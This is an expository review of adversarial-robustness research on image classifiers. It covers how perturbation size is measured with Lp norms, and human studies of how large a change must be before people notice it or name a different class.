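# Measuring how large an image perturbation must be before people change the class label

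## Perturbation budgets, human labels and the distance to a label change

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "7". Researchers test its robustness by letting an attacker alter each picture slightly and counting how often the classifier's label changes. The test makes sense only if the correct label stays the same. If an attacker has turned a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, a classifier that still answers "dog" is wrong. Testers therefore cap the size of the alteration and assume that people would still give every picture under the cap its original label. Checking this assumption requires measuring how large an alteration must be before people name a different class.

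Most of the research uses three image datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes, many as narrow as a single dog breed.

### Measuring the size of a change

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. An MNIST digit, 28 pixels square, is a list of 784 values. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and an ImageNet photograph cropped to 224 pixels square has 150,528. Image files normally allow 256 levels per value. Researchers usually rescale each value to run from 0 to 1, so the smallest step is 1/255, and "8/255" means a change of eight levels.

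The perturbation, written Δ, is the altered list minus the original one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three usual ways to measure its size, all from one family:

‖Δ‖p = (|Δ₁|^p + |Δ₂|^p + … + |Δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 2, this is L2, the ordinary Euclidean length. As p approaches infinity, the largest entry dominates, which gives L∞, the largest change to any single value. L0 counts what changed. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a colour pixel counts once even if all three of its values change.

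A limit on one distance allows some changes that a limit on another would forbid. For example, a greyscale image might have four pixels with values 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. Raising the second by 0.3 and lowering the fourth by 0.4 gives an L0 of 2, an L∞ of 0.4 and an L2 of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Changing all four original values by 0.25 instead, some up and some down, gives an L0 of 4 and an L∞ of 0.25, but L2 is still 0.5.

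All three distances are computed from pixel values, without regard to what the picture shows. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most pictures, is a large change by any Lp measure. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, adds the reverse case, where removing a few important edges can change what people see while the distance stays small. Carlini and Wagner knew the measures were imperfect and left finding a better one to others.

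### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For each picture, they searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would make a neural network return a wrong label of their choosing. They succeeded on every network they studied. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in one set as an ostrich, though the typical change per pixel value was about 0.0065, less than two levels out of 255. They had expected networks to withstand such changes "because small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image".

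Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of why tiny changes can fool a network. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of n values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, shifts the sum by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The shift grows with n, while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel.

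"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" first justifies using L∞ by the precision of image files. A file discards differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier has no reason to respond to them. But the paper uses ε = 0.25 on MNIST, about 64 levels, which precision cannot justify. A footnote defends this budget on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without difficulty, so the argument now depends on a claim about human perception.

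The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker needs access to the network's internals and fixes a budget ε, the largest perturbation allowed. The attack uses the network's loss, a number that is high when the network gives the original label a low probability.

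1. Start at a random point within ε of the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project back into the budget. For L∞, pull any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to that limit. For L2, shrink the whole perturbation until its length is ε.
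5. Repeat for a set number of steps, then try again from other starting points and keep the most damaging result.

One round of the L∞ version is x ← Π[x + α · sign(∇L)], where Π is the projection. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, for example, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) trained CIFAR-10 models against ten steps of 2/255 under a budget of 8/255. Without projection, those steps could change a pixel value by up to 20/255. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label reverses the sign of the step to lower the loss for that label.

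PGD searches for damaging perturbations and can miss the most damaging ones. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better, though they allowed that isolated, more damaging perturbations might exist.

Adversarial training trains a network on attacked pictures. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as choosing the network's parameters to minimise the average, over the data, of the maximum loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. In practice, the trainer attacks each picture in a batch with PGD against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. Mądry and colleagues' best networks kept over 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks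 they tried.

In adversarial training, each perturbed image keeps its original label, and nobody checks whether that label still fits. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the procedure to asking a labeller about new points, except that a rule replaces the human by copying the label of a nearby point. If a perturbation within the budget has turned an image of a cat into an image of a dog, training pushes the network to label the dog as a cat.

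*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, defines robust accuracy as the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing this exactly is intractable in general, so the leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, each applied only to the pictures the model still classified correctly after the previous ones. These attacks can miss perturbations that would cause an error, so the reported score is an upper bound on robust accuracy. In early 2021, the leading CIFAR-10 model labelled 92.23% of unaltered pictures correctly and 66.56% under attack. Every error under attack lowered its score, whether or not a person would still have seen the original class.

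### The assumption that labels survive

Croce and colleagues take their budgets from earlier literature. They use 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. They describe these as values at which the true label should stay the same for every ordinary input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an influential critique of defences, goes further and treats any two images a small distance apart as visually identical.

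To test the assumption one has to write down what people would answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, represent the human labeller as a function O. Given any list of pixel values at all, O returns either one of the classes or the symbol ⊥, meaning "no class". For digits, ⊥ is the answer to a picture that nobody could read as a digit. The label-preservation assumption then reads:

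O(x + Δ) = O(x) for every test picture x and every Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

This claim is strong because it covers every picture in the test set and, for each picture, every direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. One counterexample refutes it, though a tester will care more about how common counterexamples are. They may not be rare even at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks on one defence at this budget "not infrequently" also changed what people saw.

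O is an idealisation, since people disagree about labels. Tramèr and colleagues approximated it by showing each altered digit to a group of people and accepting a new label when at least 70% of them gave it. The choice of threshold hardly matters for clean digits, because almost everyone agrees on them, but it matters more for pictures between classes. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that pictures near a network's class boundaries will also divide human observers. For pictures that divide people, thresholds of 50% and 90% define different versions of O and can give different distances to the label change.

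Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) observe in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that a perturbed photograph probably no longer corresponds to any physical scene, so there is no real object to determine its correct label. They instead used the label that people had given the clean picture and assumed that their perturbations were too small to change it.

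### The label-change distance

For a picture x whose original class is y, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation as

ε∗(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

ε∗(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation of image x after which people name a class other than the original. Its value depends on the image and the choice of Lp distance. Perturbations that leave people unable to name any class do not count, so a budget below ε∗(x) rules out a new class but might still allow a perturbation that makes the image unrecognizable.

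When a tester sets ε above ε∗(x), the test penalises correct behaviour. Some perturbation within the budget changes the class people assign to the image, but a model must keep the old label to get a perfect robustness score. Tramèr and colleagues call this error an invariance example. Setting ε below ε∗(x) leaves the model unprotected against larger perturbations that may not change the class for people, such as a slight shift of the picture.

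A better distance would place every picture of the same class nearer to x than any picture of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because a programmer who had one could store a single reference picture per class and label every new picture correctly by finding its nearest reference.

Because ε∗(x) is a minimum over all directions, one successful perturbation proves that ε∗(x) is no larger than that perturbation, but failed attempts in some directions don't prove a lower bound. Replacing the whole picture with one from another class gives a loose upper bound. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) put the typical L2 distance between two ImageNet pictures at about 130, where the largest possible is about 388. Editing the picture gives a much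 tighter bound. Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple with an L2 change of 19 and a hermit crab into a strawberry with one of 22.

Failed attempts to change the label don't establish a lower bound on the distance, since a smaller perturbation that changes it may exist in a direction nobody tried. Carlini and Wagner describe the same problem for classifiers, where attacks give upper bounds on robustness and only proofs give lower bounds. Such a proof is at least conceivable for a network because its equations are known, but nobody has the equations for O.

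Even if random noise fails to change people's labels, a perturbation of the same size in another direction may change them. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people still name objects correctly under random perturbations with an L2 norm of up to about 30. But a random perturbation in n dimensions has on average only about 1/√n of its length along any one chosen direction. For an ImageNet picture that fraction is 1/388, so noise of length 30 moves the picture about 0.08 towards any particular alternative. When Gaziv and colleagues used a robust model to choose the direction, perturbations of the same length led people to stop reporting the original class about 90% of the time.

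### Four events that are easy to confuse

A person looking at a perturbed image may notice that someone has altered it, judge it different from the original when shown both, become unable to name anything in it, or see another class. Papers on robustness often conflate these responses, usually by using the word "imperceptible". But the responses occur at different perturbation sizes, and only seeing another class determines ε∗.

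Studies of whether people notice perturbations have produced fairly consistent results. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) asked volunteers to identify the perturbed image in an experiment with faces. They did no better than chance at an L∞ of 4/255, and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255. Redgrave and Czajka likewise found that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations tested and noticed larger ones with some regularity. These detection thresholds don't measure how large a perturbation must be to change the class label, because people can notice that a face looks slightly grainy and still label it a face.

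Elsayed and colleagues chose a perturbation of 32/255 for their photographs so that people could see it on the screen but would still name the original class if they had unlimited time. When the researchers flashed the pictures for about 63 milliseconds, the perturbations shifted people's choices. The class a person reports therefore depends on viewing time as well as on the picture.

Gilmer and colleagues note that whether two pictures look different also depends on how much time and motivation the observer has to look for differences. They doubt that the visibility of a change matters much for security. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, and viewers can see the cropping but don't mind as long as they can watch the fight.

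If people cannot tell two pictures apart under any conditions, they have no basis for labelling them differently. As a perturbation grows, the altered picture must therefore become distinguishable from the original no later than its class changes. However, the class can change without people noticing an alteration when they see only the altered picture. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, and a person who sees only the result may read a 5 and suspect nothing.

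Making an image unrecognisable is also different from changing its label. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits, with a standard deviation of 1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. The digits became hardly readable, yet a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. They also made adversarial digits with changes of about 0.06 per pixel, and the networks these were built for misclassified all of them.

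An experiment can also merge different outcomes by limiting the answers people can give. Gaziv and colleagues offered nine animal categories and no "none of these" option. Perturbations built to drive a model away from the original class moved about 90% of human answers off it, but that figure includes both people who saw a different animal and people who saw nothing nameable and had to choose an animal anyway. Perturbations built to induce one chosen class led people to pick that class about 60% of the time. This is better evidence that people saw a new class, because guessing would produce the chosen class only 11% of the time.

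### Comparing sizes across image formats

An L2 of 2 is a large change to a digit and a very small one to an ImageNet photograph, because the photograph spreads it over nearly two hundred times as many values. Dividing by the square root of the number of values corrects for this:

root-mean-square change per value = ‖Δ‖₂ / √n

Szegedy and colleagues reported their results as root-mean-square change, which has the advantage of not depending on resolution. Doubling the width and height of both an image and its perturbation quadruples n and doubles L2, but leaves the root-mean-square change and L∞ unchanged.

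The same square root links L2 to L∞. If no value changes by more than ε, the L2 length is at most ε√n, and it equals ε√n only when every value changes by ε.

| Format | Values (n) | √n, the largest possible L2 | L2 ceiling when L∞ is 8/255 | Root-mean-square change when L2 is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 grey | 784 | 28 | 0.88 | 9.1/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1.74 | 4.6/255 |
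| ImageNet, 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 388 | 12.2 | 0.66/255 |

The L2 of 30 used by Gaziv and colleagues comes to about 20/255 per value. That is well above ImageNet's usual L∞ budget of 4/255, which limits L2 to about 6.1. On CIFAR-10, the leaderboard's L2 budget of 0.5 averages 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly, but it also lets an attacker change a single value by half its range. The L∞ budget of 8/255 forbids that change but lets every value move by 8/255, which would exceed the L2 budget.

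Units need checking before any such comparison. Elsayed and colleagues write ε = 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is about 0.125 on a scale of 0 to 1. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports root-mean-square figures as L2 distances. Goodfellow and colleagues give ε = 0.007 for their best-known example, a panda that a network classified as a gibbon. This is the smallest step of an 8-bit file, which would be 1/255 (about 0.004) on a scale of 0 to 1, but they measured it on the network's own input scale.

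An average per value also doesn't show where the change falls. If an edit alters a fraction s of the values by a typical amount c, its L2 is c√(sn). On an ImageNet photograph, changing the values of an object that fills less than 3% of the frame by 0.3 each gives an L2 of 19, the size of the goldfinch-to-pineapple edit. Spread evenly over the whole picture, that is about 12/255 per value. Tramèr and colleagues show on the same photograph that random noise of the same L2 is imperceptible.

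## Choosing what to ask people: whether they see a change or which class they see

Experimenters can test directly whether a perturbation has changed the class by asking people to name what they see. Many ask something else, such as whether people notice any change, and the answers can differ widely for the same picture. A reported threshold therefore means little unless the reader knows which question people answered.

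| What people do | What they look at | What their answers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Name the class | One picture | Label change, and also recognition loss if they may answer "none" |
| Say whether two pictures are the same | The original and an altered version, one after the other | Whether people can tell the two apart |
| Increase the perturbation until they see a change | The original, then altered versions of it | The size at which people can tell the two apart |
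| Say whether someone has altered a picture | One picture | Whether people notice an alteration |
| Pick the pictures closest to the original | The original and several altered versions | An order of similarity |

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, used people's judgments of similarity to build an attack on a classifier. A program proposed up to 20 altered versions of a picture, a person picked those closest to the original, and the program generated new versions from them until the classifier made a mistake. People had to answer only around ten of these questions. The researchers chose this task because people are better at stating preferences than at rating similarity with numbers. But knowing which pictures look closest to the original doesn't show whether people would still put even the closest one in the same class.

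### Naming the class

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people could still read MNIST digits after an attack that changes as few pixels as possible. The attack calculates how each pixel affects a network's score for every digit. It then picks a pair of pixels that together raise the score of the attacker's target digit and lower the other digits' scores, sets both pixels to the maximum value, and repeats. It succeeded 97.1% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or 32 out of 784.

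In the human study, 349 people on the online job platform Mechanical Turk each looked at three pictures and said whether each one showed a digit and, if so, which one. Asking both questions distinguishes pictures people no longer recognise as digits from those they see as a different digit, which a choice among ten digits cannot do. People recognised 97.4% of unaltered digits as digits and named 95.3% correctly. When an attack changed up to 14.29% of the pixels, they recognised 95% and named 90% correctly. When it changed more than that, they named 71% correctly.

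A further experiment varied how strongly the attack changed each pixel. When it moved values by up to 0.7 of the full range, people named the digits about as well as the originals. At the full range, accuracy fell to about 90%. (The groups in the three experiments add up to 461, so some people presumably took part in more than one.)

Papernot and colleagues concluded that people "cannot perceive the perturbation". Their data don't support this, because they never asked participants whether they noticed anything. A limit of 14.29% allows 112 pixels at full brightness, and someone can see these speckles and still read the digit.

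The 14.29% figure is also not a safe limit for keeping the label, because the attack chose its pixels for their effect on a network. Changing the same number of other pixels might affect people much more. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested this in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* by building perturbations to mislead people as well.

The researchers recruited 399 people in the United States and ran a separate study for each of L0, L2 and L∞. In each, one group saw original pictures, another saw pictures altered by an ordinary attack, and a third saw pictures altered to mislead both people and a network. Each participant labelled 25 pictures, choosing from ten classes, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

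Showing the original and altered images to separate groups prevents priming. A person who has just seen a clean 3 is likely to read its altered version as a 3, even if someone who hadn't seen the original would call it a 5. Sharif and colleagues also point out that if the groups give different answers, the images are definitely dissimilar, but if they agree, the images are only probably similar, since two quite different photographs of dogs would also get the same answer.

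| Perturbation size | Original pictures | Ordinary attack | Altered to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 4–5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1, about 25/255 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Each percentage is the share of answers that matched the original label. For the L0 study, a member of the team edited 75 digits by hand in a photo editor, trying to change as few pixels as possible while checking the network's response. The edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, about 35 per digit. The ordinary attack, from Papernot and colleagues, changed slightly more, 4.90%.

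People gave the hand-edited digits their original label only 3% of the time, and the majority vote matched the original label for none of the 75 images. Guessing among ten digits would have matched about 10% of the time, so people evidently saw other digits. They were also nearly as confident (4.19) as the people who saw the originals (4.47). If the human label is the standard, people classified the edited images correctly and the original labels no longer applied, though Sharif and colleagues describe these as images that people misclassify.

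The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret because nobody edited these photographs towards another class. A program steered the attack using structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares brightness, contrast and local patterns in small windows and equals 1 for identical pictures. The ordinary L2 attack started from a version with high SSIM to the original, and the misleading one started from a version with low SSIM. Both kept the perturbation at a length of 6. For L∞, the program raised or lowered SSIM after each step of PGD.

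A low SSIM score means that a picture has lost its original structure, which can leave it unrecognizable. Average confidence fell to 2.97 in the L2 study and 3.04 in the L∞ study. Participants had no "none of these" option, so some wrong answers may be guesses.

These perturbations were also large compared with those in current benchmarks. An L2 of 6 is twelve times RobustBench's CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, and an L∞ of 0.1 is about three times its budget of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues chose the L2 value by trial and error because they had found no published limit on how large an L2 change could be without people noticing it. They accept that people might withstand smaller perturbations, but reply that attacks on networks might then fail too. This reply is somewhat convincing for the networks they attacked, which Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist perturbations, but less so for standard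 models, which much smaller changes can fool.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Sharif and colleagues use their results to complete a logical argument. Let D be a distance and ε a limit on it. Testers use the condition D(x, x′) ≤ ε to pick out the altered pictures x′ that look similar to the original x. For this to work perfectly, it has to hold in both directions:

- The condition is necessary if every similar picture satisfies it.
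- The condition is sufficient if every picture that satisfies it is similar.

Slight rotations and shifts show that two images can look alike without a small Lp distance between them. Sharif and colleagues give two CIFAR-10 examples, a dog and a horse, that look almost the same after a small movement. Yet the perturbations change at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values and have an L2 of at least 15.83 and an L∞ of at least 0.87. An attacker who stays within a small Lp limit will never find such images, and a defender who trains only within that limit may have no protection against them.

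The human studies test whether keeping a perturbation within a small limit is sufficient to preserve the class people see. Hand-edited digits satisfied a small L0 limit and still looked like different digits. An attacker who relies on such a limit may therefore produce pictures for which the network's new answer is correct. A defender who trains on those pictures with their original labels trains the network to give answers that people would call wrong. Sharif and colleagues add that earlier attacks may still have produced pictures that looked unchanged. The limit allows pictures that people would assign to a new class, but an attack aimed only at a network is not designed to find them.

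A tester can lower a budget to exclude pictures that look different or raise it to include pictures that look the same, but on CIFAR-10 no single L2 or L∞ budget does both. An L2 budget would have to be at least 15.83 to include the shifted dog and horse, and a budget of 6 already admits pictures that many people mislabel. For L∞, the corresponding figures are 0.87 and 0.1.

Combining several distances doesn't automatically help. Requiring a picture to pass two tests can exclude some misleading pictures, but it also rejects any similar picture that fails either test. Requiring it to pass only one can accept shifted pictures that the other test would reject, but it also accepts every misleading picture that passes at least one test.

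SSIM also has problems. It gives the shifted horse a score of only 0.36. In another example, an editor replaced Judi Dench's face in a portrait with Daniel Craig's, and the result had an SSIM of 0.95 with the original. Adding random noise to the original portrait gave an SSIM of only 0.87, though the image still showed Judi Dench.

### Finding the point where a change becomes noticeable

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) objected that asking people to name an image is not sensitive enough for attacks meant to escape notice, because people can see small changes in a normal-sized photograph well before they would call it something else. They also reviewed 32 papers to find out why researchers use Lp distances. Of these, 27 used the distances in attacks. A fifth of those 27 assumed without evidence that the distances match human perception, half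 followed earlier papers, and the rest gave no justification.

Their experiment measured the just-noticeable difference, a standard quantity in psychology for the smallest change a person can detect. Participants saw an original 299-by-299-pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat. Each press of the right arrow key made the perturbation one step stronger, and the left arrow undid a step. They submitted the picture as soon as it looked different from the original. They could always go back to check the original, which someone inspecting pictures in practice usually could not do.

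Every participant repeated this for ten kinds of perturbation on each photograph. Eight changed a chosen set of values by the same amount, moving dark values up and bright values down. The sets ranged from a single value to all 268,203, and were rectangles, scattered dots or patches around the animal's eyes. The other two kinds came from attacks on a network, one of them PGD. In four further trials, the photograph stayed the same until the twentieth step and then turned very noisy. Sen and colleagues kept only the 42 of 68 people who stopped within two steps of that point in all four trials.

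The equal-sized changes allow a neat test of every Lp distance at once. If a perturbation changes s values by an amount a each, its size is

‖Δ‖p = a · s^(1/p)

Two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount therefore have the same size for any p. People noticed such perturbations at different amounts, so no Lp distance determines what they notice. On the cat, people noticed a change to 288 red values at a median of 37 levels out of 255 when the values were around the eyes, and 62 when they were scattered over the picture. Colour mattered as well. On the panda, people noticed changes to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels (also 288 values) at 31 levels, and changes to the red value of 288 scattered pixels at 57.5.

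On the panda, people noticed a change to a large central rectangle at 6 levels, but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Lp distances predict the opposite order, because changing more values by the same amount makes a perturbation larger. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the rectangle stood out against the black and white fur.

They then looked for the best approximation among Lp distances, SSIM, earth mover's distance (here, the least total movement needed to turn one picture's histogram of values into the other's) and the distance between two pictures in the last hidden layer of Inception V3, a neural network. Under a perfect measure, every just-noticeable version of a photograph would be the same distance from it. They therefore divided each measure's values by its distance between the photograph and a black picture, and computed how much the results varied. The L3 distance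 varied least.

The rectangles on the cat suggest why an intermediate p fitted best. Enlarging the rectangle from 288 to 30,603 values, about 106 times as many, lowered the median noticeable change from 35 levels to 12, a factor of about 3. Under L∞ it should have stayed the same, because the number of values makes no difference. L2 predicts a fall by a factor of about 10 (√106), and L1 a factor of 106. L3 predicts a factor of 4.7, which is closer. But L3 does not account for where a change falls or which colours it affects, so it cannot explain the results for the eyes or the coloured dots. Sen and colleagues caution against using L3, or any of the other measures, to define a small change.

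The network-based distance did worst. On the macaw, its median value for a just-noticeable change was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD. This is understandable, since PGD changes what a network computes while changing the picture very little, and the distance was computed with the same network that PGD attacked.

### Judging whether two pictures are the same

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi found that a different network-based distance did much better. They showed people an ImageNet photograph and a perturbed version in random order, each for one second with a quarter-second blank screen in between, and asked whether the pictures were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three budgets each. Participants called identical pictures different 4.1% of the time.

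For L∞ attacks, people called 7% of pairs different at 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. For L2 attacks, they called 8% different at a perturbation length of 2.4, 12% at 4.7 and 51% at 9.4. So at 4/255, the usual L∞ budget for ImageNet, people mostly saw no difference between pictures shown this briefly.

The short exposure probably made changes much harder to notice. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, where participants could flip back and forth between versions, the median participant noticed a PGD perturbation of the macaw when its root-mean-square change was about 2 levels per value. The L2 length of 4.7 amounts to about 3 levels, yet people who saw those pairs briefly called only 12% of them different. The two experiments also used different pictures and attacked different networks.

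Laidlaw and colleagues compared the answers with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a distance that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. Each layer of an image network produces a grid of numbers, with many numbers, called channels, at each position. These record the patterns the layer has found there. To compute LPIPS in the version used here:

1. Run both pictures through the same network and record the output of several layers.
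2. At each position in each layer, rescale the list of channel values to length 1, so that only their proportions count.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that layers with large grids don't dominate.
4. Join all the values into one long list φ(x) for each picture x, and take the Euclidean distance between the two lists:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

The original LPIPS also weights the values to fit a set of human judgments, but Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out.

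With AlexNet, the correlation between LPIPS and the share of "different" answers was 0.94. The correlation for L2 was lower, below even that for an untrained network. These correlations are between averages over whole attacks, so the 0.94 is evidence that LPIPS can rank attacks by how visible they usually are. Averaging removes the differences between pictures, so the result doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will see the change in a particular picture.

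Several differences could explain why Sen and colleagues found a network distance so poor. They used only the last hidden layer, without rescaling, and measured distance with the network under attack. But LPIPS also loses accuracy when an attack targets it. Laidlaw and colleagues designed two attacks that search within a fixed LPIPS limit. At a limit of 0.5, people said the images differed in 9% of pairs from one attack and 27% from the other. At a limit of 1, the rates were 25% and 45%.

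Laidlaw and colleagues later use LPIPS to limit perturbations in adversarial training. Their ε∗ is the distance below which people cannot tell two pictures apart, and is easy to confuse with Tramèr and colleagues' ε∗, the distance to a change of class. They note that the two can differ, since an attacker can stick a conspicuous patch on a picture without changing what it shows.

### Spotting altered pictures

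People who see an attacked picture outside a laboratory seldom have the original for comparison. Recent attacks often have a practical purpose. The perturbations in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, for example, are meant to stop others from using someone's photographs to train an image generator on their likeness. In the paper's examples, the perturbations stay within 4/255.

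Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested attacks that make commercial AI models describe a different picture from the one they receive. Participants labelled each of 50 pictures, 25 perturbed and 25 clean in random order, as perturbed or clean. They identified 42% of the perturbed pictures at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

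Zhao and colleagues infer that 58% of the perturbed pictures at 16/255 pass human inspection. But the participants were cautious: they correctly labelled 98% of the clean pictures in that test, and 93.1% at 8/255. Someone who answers "clean" whenever in doubt will miss many perturbed pictures and make few false accusations. Signal detection theory separates this caution from the ability to tell the pictures apart. In its simplest form, it treats each picture as giving the viewer a certain strength of evidence, normally distributed with the same spread for clean and perturbed pictures. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

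d′ = z(share of perturbed pictures identified) − z(share of clean pictures called perturbed)

where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. This gives about 1.85 at 16/255 and 0.88 at 8/255. With that ability, people who saw one clean and one perturbed picture side by side would pick the perturbed one about 90% of the time at 16/255 and 73% at 8/255. A detection rate of 42% can therefore come from people who see the perturbations quite well.

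Zhao and colleagues also compared four attacks at the same budget of 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack, and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. They selected 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from M-Attack and 32% from its successor, M-Attack-V2.

These percentages only rank the attacks. The experimenters had told participants that exactly half the pictures were perturbed, but all of them were. Since everyone had to select 20, the four rates were bound to average 50%, and a very conspicuous attack would lower the rates of the others. An attack with a rate of 30% might be plainly visible by itself.

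The ranking still shows that a shared L∞ budget is a poor guide to visibility, partly because attacks use different amounts of that budget. The root-mean-square change was about 9/255 for M-Attack and 11/255 for M-Attack-V2, compared with 14.5/255 for AnyAttack and 15/255 for SSA-CWA. But people picked out AnyAttack much more often than SSA-CWA, even though SSA-CWA's perturbations were slightly larger, so the pattern of the change must matter as well as its size.

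### What a detection threshold says about a label threshold

Suppose an experimenter perturbs a picture by increasing amounts in a fixed direction v. Let t(v) be the smallest perturbation size at which people can tell the result from the original under the best viewing conditions, and let c(v) be the smallest size at which they name another class. People cannot label indistinguishable pictures differently, so t(v) ≤ c(v) in every direction. Therefore ε∗, the smallest c(v) over all directions, is at least as large as the smallest t(v).

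That would be a valid lower bound on ε∗, but a study measures t(v) in only a few directions, and t(v) varies widely from one direction to another. On the macaw, Sen and colleagues' participants noticed PGD at a median L2 of 4.1, while a change spread evenly over all values had to reach 17.3 before they noticed it. Someone who measured only the even change might have concluded that people miss every perturbation below 17.

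Even a correct bound might be far too low to be useful as a label threshold. Laidlaw and colleagues found that people told about half the image pairs apart at an L2 norm of 9.4. In Gaziv and colleagues' nine-way naming task, the perturbations that moved most answers off the original class had an L2 norm about three times as large. The two studies used different photographs and attacks, so this comparison is rough.

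When people see only the altered picture, their threshold for detecting a change gives no lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the class label. The people who confidently read new digits in Sharif and colleagues' hand-edited pictures had no originals to compare them with.

Nor does a visible perturbation show that the label has changed, as Papernot and colleagues' speckled but readable digits illustrate.

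## Making small perturbations that change the class by editing or blending images

Tramèr and colleagues used pictures of other digits to guide their search for the smallest perturbation that changes what people see. They couldn't follow a gradient, as an attack on a network does, because nobody can compute one for human judgment. If a handwritten 3, slightly turned or shifted, nearly coincides with an 8, the few pixels where they differ are good candidates to change to turn the 8 into a 3.

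Their search does not use the classifiers under test, so researchers can make one set of altered digits, pay people to label it once, and test any number of models on it. If people put an altered digit in a new class, it is an invariance example for every model that keeps the old label.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) had earlier changed what images showed without changing a network's hidden activations, and they set no limit on the size of the change. A limit is essential when only the final label has to stay the same, because otherwise any ordinary 3 that a model misreads as an 8 would count as an invariance example for every 8 in the dataset.

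### Turning one digit into another

To change as few pixels of a digit x as possible, the program of Tramèr and colleagues works as follows:

1. Take the training digits with a different label from x, leaving out the 20% that look least typical.
2. Make many versions of each, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, sheared by up to 20% and resized by up to 50%. People should still read these as the same digits.
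3. Pick the version that differs from x in the fewest pixels.
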